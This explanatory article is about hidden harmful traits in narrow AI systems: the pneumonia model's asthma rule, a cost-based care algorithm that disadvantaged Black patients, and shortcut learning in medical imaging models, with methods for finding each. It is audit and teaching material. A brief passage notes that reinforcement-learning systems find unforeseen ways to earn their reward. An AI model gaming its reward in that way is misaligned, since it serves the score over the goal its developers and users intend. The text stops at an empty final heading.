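# Hidden harmful traits in narrow AI systems, and how to find them

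## How a narrow AI system can pass its tests and still be harmful

A narrow AI system is built or tuned for one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading chest X-rays, setting prices or sorting patients by risk. Developers usually judge such a system by its score on examples they held back while building it. A high score is good evidence that the system will do well on more examples of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about what will happen once people act on its output. A system can therefore pass every test its developers set and still have a tendency that harms people in use. Researchers still cite a case from a 1990s pneumonia project in the United States.

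### The asthma rule

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) sought to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs far less. They built eight models from the hospital records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 more. The models predicted who would survive the hospital stay from 46 findings about each patient, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and any history of asthma. They performed well, and their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30 percent of patients whom a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 percent died.

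The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A person cannot easily tell from the weights what such a network has learned. Another method in the project produced rules that people can read, such as predicting high risk if the systolic blood pressure is below 60 (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). This method also produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

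Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the project's physicians about the rule. The physicians thought it probably described the records correctly. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), they reasoned that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals treat them as high-risk patients, sometimes sending them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics in the data had almost half the other patients' chance of dying, Caruana said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018).

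If a hospital had used the model as intended and sent low-risk patients home, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk. No hospital did this, so the deaths are only a prediction. The explanation for why asthmatics fared better is also based on the physicians' judgement, and no published analysis of treatment times supports it, although it is hard to think of a more plausible one.

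The model estimated the probability of death given a patient's findings *and the care that such patients had received in the past*. An admission decision needs the probability of death given the same findings *if the patient goes home*. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the first probability the risk "under current care" and argues that a treatment decision needs a separate prediction for each option the doctor is considering. Suppose, for illustration, that 6 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive treatment, that 11 in 100 other patients die with ordinary hospital care, and that 25 in 100 asthmatics would die at home. A perfect model of the hospital records would give asthmatics a risk of 6 percent, lower than the 11 percent for other patients. The 25 percent risk does not appear in the records, because they include no one treated at home.

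Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They explained that ideal data would never exist because randomly assigning severely ill people to home treatment would be unethical. They added that a useful decision aid probably needed high accuracy, but that high accuracy was not enough. Nobody could tell from the assumption alone which patients it would be wrong about.

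The project rejected the neural networks because they might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody had noticed. Nobody had found even the asthma rule inside a network; the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it from the same records. Caruana and colleagues list several possible repairs, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The project instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each finding a single weight. Its asthma weight also had the wrong sign, but a person could see it and change it.

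### A model that doctors could read and edit

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the hospital records with a generalized additive model, which gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also has terms for pairs of findings:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (death or survival), β₀ sets the average level of risk, fⱼ is the curve for one finding, and fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of findings. The function g turns a probability into log odds, so the contributions can be added. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent, and a total of 0 to a risk of 50 percent. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor could view each one as a graph.

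The asthma graph immediately showed the old pattern, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. An expert could set that term to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had noticed neither pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care was again the cause.

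Readability has limits as a safeguard. Someone has to recognise that a curve is wrong, which is easy for asthma but much harder for the small jump in risk that the same model showed at age 86. The corrected value also has to come from medical judgement, because it can't be learned from the records. Editing the term is better than deleting the asthma column, and Caruana advises keeping such variables in the data. Without the column, the model may still learn the same pattern from other findings that go with asthma, such as wheezing.

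### Why the test did not catch it

The pneumonia models used *supervised learning*, in which developers collect examples, each labeled with the right answer, and a procedure called *training* adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. For the 1997 neural network, the label was 0 for a patient who survived and 1 for a patient who died. The procedure fed in a patient's findings, compared the output with the label, and shifted the network's roughly 600 weights slightly to reduce the difference. It went through the whole set of patients 20,000 times. Training favors any pattern that helps predict the label, regardless of why the pattern exists.

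A model with enough weights can fit chance details of its training examples and then fail on new ones, a fault called overfitting. Developers guard against it with a *held-out test*, which uses examples kept back from training but drawn from the same source. Cooper and colleagues split their records at random, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. A random split makes the test fair, but it also meant that the asthmatics in the test set had received the same prompt care as those in the training set. A model that rated them low-risk was therefore right about them in both sets, and the test did not reveal the asthma problem.

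A common score for such tests is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a model scores a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported AUCs on a second set of pneumonia patients of 0.863 for the best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. Choosing a readable model need not lose that much accuracy. Logistic regression had reached 0.829 with half as many training cases, and the rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network statistically. On the larger hospital dataset, the additive model reached 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

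AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so ranking asthmatics as low-risk can only have helped the model's score on these records. A developer who corrected the asthma term should expect the AUC to stay the same or fall slightly. Trying to maximise AUC therefore gave developers no reason to make the correction.

The same failure occurs with current methods. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return, using 435 patients from a British trial. They made one finding in each patient's record worse, held the others fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. When they worsened carcinoma in situ, a sign of more advanced disease, the predicted risk fell in 90.2 percent of cases. Yet the model's AUC was 0.718, against 0.723 for a version constrained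 to move in the medically expected direction, a difference well within chance. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, did not reveal the problem either, nor did the usual chart of which findings most affect the predictions.

Heavier treatment of sicker patients is again the likely cause, though Abbas and colleagues could not separate treatment from severity in their data. It cannot fully explain the results, because the model also reversed the effect of the number of tumours in 19.7 percent of cases, even though the raw data for that factor ran in the expected direction. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of heart risk, simulated a fall in blood lipids, which trials have shown to be beneficial. In one group of patients, models without medical constraints predicted a higher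 risk for 46 to 100 percent of participants.

A held-out test is also reliable only if future cases resemble past ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. It can have a cause outside the system, such as a hospital buying a different scanner. In the pneumonia project, following the model's own advice would have caused it, because asthmatics would have been at home without intensive care, and the hospital records contained no such patients.

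Some narrow systems learn without labels, through *reinforcement learning*. The system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Developers choose the reward, and training finds behaviour that scores well, including behaviour they did not foresee. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that learned this way and beat a Swiss champion by half a second on one track. After the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions easily outflew the drones.

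### What counts as a hidden trait

A *hidden trait* is a stable tendency of a system that its usual tests do not reveal. It is a regular relation between inputs and outputs, and nobody has to intend it; the people who built the 600-weight network wanted to help patients with asthma. Such traits may be very common. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data had learned half a dozen or so patterns that were true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This was an experienced researcher's impression, and he offered no count, but it is consistent with the several such patterns that the additive model revealed in a single dataset.

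It helps to keep hidden traits apart from three other sources of harm, since each calls for a different response.

*Random error* has no consistent direction. Some patients with good findings die anyway, and a noisy measurement can push a prediction either way. When Cooper and colleagues had five models each pick out the safest 30 percent of patients, 31 of the patients chosen by at least one model died. Twelve of these had been chosen by only one model each, and only one had been chosen by all five. Combining models can cancel some random error, though the researchers gained little from it. Combining them does not remove a systematic trait such as the asthma rule, which pushes predictions for a recognisable group in one direction. Three different methods learned that rule from the project's data, so an average of the three would contain it too.

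In *deliberate misuse*, a person intends the harm. They may use a sound system for a harmful purpose or tamper with its inputs. For example, researchers put stickers on stop signs, and a vision model misclassified the signs as speed limit signs. A hidden weakness may make the attack easier, but a system can be misused without one.

A system that works as specified can also cause harm. Caruana points out that an insurer setting its prices by predicted deaths would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the predictions more accurate. The resulting prices may still harm customers. In that case the harm comes from the purpose the insurer chose, and further testing of the model will not remove it.

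The line between this last kind of harm and a hidden trait is not always clear. The pneumonia models also met their written specification, which was to predict death in hospital. The asthma rule was a dangerous trait because that specification differed from the job the doctors had in mind. So nobody can certify a model as free of harmful traits in general, only for a stated use.

An examiner can look for such traits in roughly the order in which they enter a system. The examiner starts with the target, because developers often train on a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, as when death in hospital stood in for danger at home. Next, the examiner checks the data for incidental correlations that the system may use as shortcuts, and then checks which rule the system actually learned, since several rules can fit the same data. If the system learned by reinforcement, the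 examiner also has to ask what else would earn the reward. The examiner then considers how people change their behaviour in response to the output, and how hostile people might exploit the system. General models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, for a narrow task need a separate examination, because they retain abilities and habits from their earlier training. The last step is to decide whether the system should be released.

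## Checking what the system was trained to predict

Developers can train a model to predict only what someone has recorded. Hospitals record deaths, bills and diagnoses, but not how much help each patient needs, so developers use a proxy label, such as the size of the patient's bills. If the proxy differs systematically from the quantity people care about, the model learns that difference too. A held-out test cannot reveal the problem because its examples use the same proxy label.

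Suppose a health programme wants to give extra nursing care to the patients who need it most, and that need can be measured in units. Hospitals spend $1,000 a year per unit of need on patients in group A, but only $700 on patients in group B, who have poorer access to doctors. A model predicts next year's spending perfectly, and the programme admits everyone with a prediction above $9,000. Patients in group A therefore get in once their need passes 9 units, but patients in group B must pass about 12.9 (9,000 ÷ 700). Someone in group B with 12 units of need costs $8,400 and stays out, while a healthier person in group A with 9.5 units gets in. The model has an AUC of 1 for identifying patients who will cost more than $9,000. More data or a better method would not help group B, because the model's spending predictions are already perfect.

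### A cost model that allocated care

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial system that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The system used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

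Outside researchers rarely get to see a commercial system's inputs, outputs and label together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of them, plus health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the two groups at equal scores. If R is the score and H is a measure of illness in the year that the score refers to, a fair score for this purpose should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

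Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, when the two groups should have been equally sick. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients.

When the researchers compared patients' costs instead of their illness, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the system was predicting cost, the label it was trained on, about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance cannot explain this difference, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues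 point to earlier research on transport, work and childcare, patients' distrust of the health system, and unequal treatment by doctors, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

They then simulated how closing the gap would change admissions, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5 percent is a better indication of the size of the problem than of what a repaired system would achieve.

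A retraining experiment gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the label, using two thirds of the patients, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
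|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though the three models perform similarly on the usual measures and a developer could defend any of them. Doctors' judgement had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores.

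The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to one that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Cost was a considered choice of label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

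### Running the check on another system

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turned this work into instructions for organisations that use such systems. The core of the check has four steps.

1. Name the quantity people care about, starting from the decision that the output informs, and find out what the model really predicts. This can take some digging. In the playbook's example, the staff know their tool only as a "risk engine", and the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts cost.
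2. Find an independent measure of that quantity, preferably several. The measure's errors should have different causes from the label's errors.
3. Compare groups at equal score. Sort people into bins by score, and plot the average of the independent measure in each bin separately for each group. If the lines differ, the same score means different things for different groups.
4. Retrain the model on alternative labels, leaving everything else alone, and draw the plot again.

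In the invented programme above, the third step would expose the problem, because patients with a predicted cost of $9,800 have a need of 9.8 in group A and 14 in group B.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Emergency departments in the United States sort arriving patients with an index based partly on the resources each patient will probably use. A quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, but a missed heart attack can be fatal, so the rate of missed cases matters more than average need in this setting. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe asking emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then finding that the index identified those conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

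Retraining doesn't necessarily require a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that *AEquity*, a method for comparing candidate labels, identified the least biased of the three labels in the table from a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients.

The check finds a gap only between groups that the examiner thought to compare and can identify in the records. It can still miss a gap if the label and the supposedly independent measure share a fault. For example, if a model predicts diagnoses and the examiner checks it against prescriptions, people who never see a doctor will look healthy on both. Sometimes the records do not contain the quantity the examiner needs, as with the risk of death at home in the pneumonia project.

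### How developers come to choose a poor label

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. Most were working with whatever data they already had. They were flexible about validity (how well the label captures the concept), but several had strict minimums for predictive performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. Another set out to predict heart complications of diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney complications, which closely resembled measurements already among the inputs. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant said a clinical project would need more care. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how often data scientists put performance ahead of validity, but they do suggest that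 it happens because validity, unlike performance, can't be summarized in a single number.

A national child-welfare system in Latin America scores 3.9 million children each month from 280 variables, and local childhood offices use the scores to decide which children to look at first. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes how auditors tested five candidate labels for a child whose rights are at risk. They found that the developers had chosen entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family as the label, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without ever entering such a programme, because places run out, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore directs caseworkers to the children who most resemble the agency's past cases.

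The system's reported AUC was 0.94. Only about 3 in 1,000 children are separated from their families, so most of that score comes from ranking children who were never close to separation. At the threshold that triggers alerts, the model missed roughly one in four of the children whom the state separated from their families. Separation is only the label the model was trained to predict, and nobody knows how many of the children at risk it misses. The auditors delivered their report in 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so outsiders can read only the auditors' anonymised summary.

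### When no independent measure exists

Crime is the standard hard case because courts and police want to know who will commit an offence, but their records contain arrests and convictions. Suppose police arrest 30 of every 100 offenders in one district and 15 of every 100 in another that they patrol less. If a group in each district had the same predicted arrest rate, the group in the less patrolled district would have twice as many offenders per person. Even a model that predicted arrests perfectly would not reveal this difference. Checking the model against convictions would not help much, because most convictions begin with an arrest.

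An examiner can still compare the predictions with measures that have different flaws. Surveys of crime victims, for example, do not depend on where police patrol, but they rarely identify the offender, so they can test predictions about places better than predictions about people. An examiner can also vary the unknown quantity, here the share of offenders police catch, and see whether the decision changes. If assuming a slightly smaller share in one of two districts reverses their ranking, the ranking is too fragile to act on.

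Sometimes an organisation can collect the missing data. One partner of Obermeyer and colleagues wanted to find people with uncontrolled diabetes, but its records covered only patients whom doctors had tested. It trained a model on the tested patients, applied the model to everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores.

Hiring presents a similar difficulty, since employers see how well people perform only if they hire them. In practice developers often train on past decisions or ratings. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much of the raters' bias a model would inherit, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then made a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's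 by an average of b points each. For an accurate model trained on the biased label, they derived

bias = baseline bias + 2b × d

Here "bias" is how many points a model's prediction rises when the researchers rewrite an application to present the applicant as a man instead of a woman. The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the unaltered scores, and d is how much the rewriting raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the inputs carried no trace of gender, d would be 0 and the model would not pick up the added bias. The researchers left gender itself out of the inputs, but d was still 0.91 with a standard method of turning text into numbers. The baseline was −0.64, slightly against men, so an advantage of b = 1 gives men a lead of about 1.2 points.

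Their remedy was to change the inputs. They replaced general text representations with a language model's scores for each application on hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as coursework, grades and work experience. Models trained on these scores chose better-qualified groups of students with smaller disparities, despite the biased label. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found that biased labels did the most damage in datasets whose inputs strongly revealed group membership, and that removing such inputs could help. Removing only the column that records group membership is not enough. The cost model excluded race, but its inputs still included past costs, which probably reflected the spending gap. The admissions experiment tested recovery only from a bias that the researchers had added themselves, so it doesn't show whether the officers' original scores were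 a good measure of ability.

Adjusting the outputs until groups look equal is a poor substitute for a better label. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city trained it on past cases that staff had marked "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. The city reweighted the training cases, and most of that gap vanished on test data. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations without noticeably raising the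 rate at which they found problems, and the city shelved it. Some of the excess flags may have come from the mix of training cases rather than the label. More than half of those cases were positive, while staff normally flagged about 7 percent of welfare recipients.

Often an independent measure could exist, but nobody keeps the records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to find and shortlist candidates. Across about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, women and men reached shortlists at similar rates overall, but for mid-salary jobs women's rate was only 79 percent of men's. Nobody could tell whether the shortlists contained the most suitable people, because the agency does not systematically collect results after it hands over a shortlist, the dataset had no information on candidates'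 skills or experience, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching works.

If none of these options is available, the agency using the system can at least describe it accurately. Users of a model trained on arrests should know that it predicts arrests. The other choice is to abandon the project, as one data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues did. The data scientist had built an accurate model to flag coeliac disease among ordinary clinic patients, but then realised that doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, and found no way around the problem.

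### Is every label a proxy?

One might object that this check sets an impossible standard. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that labels from real-world data are at best imperfect versions of what decision-makers care about, because decisions depend on what would happen under some other course of action, which no dataset records. The replacement labels in the cost study are also proxies because, as Obermeyer and colleagues concede in the playbook, patients have to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose a chronic condition or take their blood pressure.

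This is true, but some labels are still better than others. An examiner can compare proxies and can often work out which way each one errs. The count of chronic conditions, for example, is flawed but better than cost. If poor access to doctors leaves more illness undiagnosed among Black patients, the count understates how sick they are, and the real gap at equal scores is larger than the one the researchers measured.

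How good a proxy has to be also depends on what it is used for. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measure is adequate only for a particular claim, and that a model can be accurate and formally fair while predicting the wrong target. Predicted cost is a good label for drawing up a hospital's budget for next year, but it becomes harmful when the hospital uses it to decide which patients are sick enough to need a nurse's care.

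## Testing whether the system learned the task or a shortcut

Even with a good label, a system can learn to predict it from the wrong evidence. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training and test data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. Shortcuts often depend on a *confounder*, a factor linked to both the input and the outcome, which makes the two correlate without one explaining the other. In medical imaging, the confounder is often the hospital. Hospitals use different scanners, which affects how their images look, and treat different patients, which affects how many images show disease. A model can therefore predict disease fairly well just by recognising the hospital.

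Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them from ill patients, and hospital B supplies 1,000 X-rays, 10 of them from ill patients. Each hospital's images have a distinctive marker in the corner. A model uses only the marker, giving every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Its AUC is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the ill patient scores higher, with ties counting as half. The 310 ill and 1,690 healthy patients make 523,900 pairs. In 297,000 of them the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 7,000 the ill patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, so the model ranks them wrongly. In the other 219,900 both patients come from the same hospital, so their scores tie. The AUC is therefore about 0.78.

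AUC = (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) ÷ 523,900 ≈ 0.78

Within each hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless to the doctors there. A held-out test using patients from both hospitals would still give an AUC of 0.78.

### Shortcuts in X-ray models

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent in a network in Indiana. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked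 patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined test. Going by the reported rates, about three quarters of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in that test match an ill Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly.

A second network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

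To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
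| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model scored higher on the usual test, and lower on images from Indiana, when the hospital an image came from was a better predictor of pneumonia. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent throughout.

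Early models for detecting COVID-19 were an extreme case of this problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) explains that the way researchers had collected the training images was almost ideal for producing shortcuts. The source of an image could match the patient's COVID-19 status perfectly, and known techniques for weakening a confounder do not work in that case, according to *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (University of Washington, 2021). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on a dataset built the same way as those in published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from that dataset but failed on images from new hospitals.

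Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks did so with moderate accuracy. Knee X-rays do not show what people eat or drink, so the networks must have used something else that correlated with diet. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, and differences of that kind between groups of patients are a likely explanation. Absurd targets like these can also serve as a control. If a model can "predict" one from a dataset, a similar AUC for a plausible target is weak evidence that the model has found a medical sign.

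An older story, more famous than any of these studies, is probably a legend. An army supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. Versions of the story differ in their details, and nobody has traced it to a documented experiment.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

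The most obvious way to look for a shortcut is to test the system on data from a new source, where the incidental correlations are likely to differ. Many developers do not run this test. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. They could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (24.5 percent).

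A model can score lower on outside data for reasons other than a shortcut. The new patients may be harder to diagnose, or the labels may mean something different. Mount Sinai's positive labels, for instance, included any case where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. A model whose score drops sharply may also still be better than the alternatives. The score of Zech and colleagues' combined model fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but models trained only on NIH or only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few pneumonia cases, but the extra training data may well have helped more than the shortcut hurt.

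A good score on outside data is not conclusive either, because some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that has learned to look for tubes could do well in any hospital that treats patients this way, but miss new emergency patients who do not have a tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that outside data alone cannot show that a model relies on signs of disease.

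### Scoring inside each group

An examiner can also keep the same data source and hold the suspected confounder constant by calculating the AUC separately within each hospital, age band or other group. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that predict cancer biomarkers, which are molecular features of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally measure these with genetic or chemical tests, and a model that could predict them from the stained tissue slides pathologists already prepare would be faster and cheaper. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

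Biomarkers are hard to tell apart because many of them occur together. Colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, often also have a mutation in a gene called BRAF. A model can therefore appear to detect BRAF mutations when it is actually recognising the instability, and misclassify patients who have one without the other. These errors matter because instability predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, while BRAF mutations call for drugs that block the mutated gene's effects.

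Dawood and colleagues first measured which biomarkers tended to occur together. They then scored the predictions for one biomarker separately in patients with and without another. They also grouped patients by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, and by the total number of mutations in the tumour. Performance often fell substantially within these groups.

Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study reports that a breast cancer model predicting mutations in the gene TP53 had an AUC of 0.84 across all grades, but only about 0.73 when the researchers trained and tested separate models within each grade. They also repeated the analysis in White patients alone, to check that racial differences were not responsible. In this group, a model for the oestrogen receptor, which indicates whether hormone treatment is likely to work, scored 0.85 overall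 but 0.66 for grade 1 tumours.

The researchers also tested an endometrial cancer model on a second collection of slides. For TP53 mutations in high-grade tumours, the AUC fell from 0.70 in the first collection to 0.36 in the second, which is worse than guessing. They attribute the drop to a difference between the collections in how often high-grade tumours had the mutation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUC within high-grade tumours does not depend on how common the mutation is. Some other feature that was correlated with the mutation in the first collection was probably uncorrelated or inversely correlated with it in the second, unless there were too few patients for a reliable AUC.

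One referee asked whether the result was due to the particular models used. Dawood and colleagues repeated the work with TITAN, a foundation model pre-trained on 330,000 slides, and found the same pattern. A TITAN-based model that predicted several biomarkers at once scored 0.86 for TP53 across all endometrial tumours and 0.77 for high-grade ones. In the second collection, it scored 0.74 and 0.60.

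These drops are strong evidence that the models depend on grade and on other biomarkers, but some of the lost accuracy may not have come from shortcuts. Training within a single grade leaves fewer slides to learn from, and tumours of the same grade are more alike, which makes the task harder. A mutation may also help cause the abnormal growth that pathologists grade. In that case, signs of high grade are partly real evidence of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes that evidence.

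The test can also miss a confounder that nobody thought to hold constant. Scoring the pneumonia model on Mount Sinai patients alone removed the differences between hospitals, but not those between departments. A network could tell the hospital's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100 percent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1 percent) than emergency patients (32.8 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

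### Comparing the system with a simple baseline

An examiner can also check how well a much simpler method does using only the suspected confounder. Ranking patients by hospital, for example, scored 0.861 for pneumonia. For cancer biomarkers, Dawood and colleagues used the grade a pathologist had already assigned. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that for certain tasks the slide models scored just over 80 percent, compared with around 75 percent for grade alone. In those tasks, the models therefore added little to what doctors already knew.

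The baseline can also be a deliberately limited model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness. If such a model can separate COVID-19 cases from other cases in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts. Three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither.

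A baseline measures how much a confounder could contribute, which is not necessarily how much the system uses it. Two methods can reach the same AUC using different information, so a model that only matches the grade baseline might still be using something other than grade. A model that beats the baseline may also still rely on the confounder. The pneumonia model's AUC of 0.931 was well above the 0.861 from ranking by hospital, but the model achieved it by combining the hospital with a more modest ability to read X-rays.

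### Masking or altering the image

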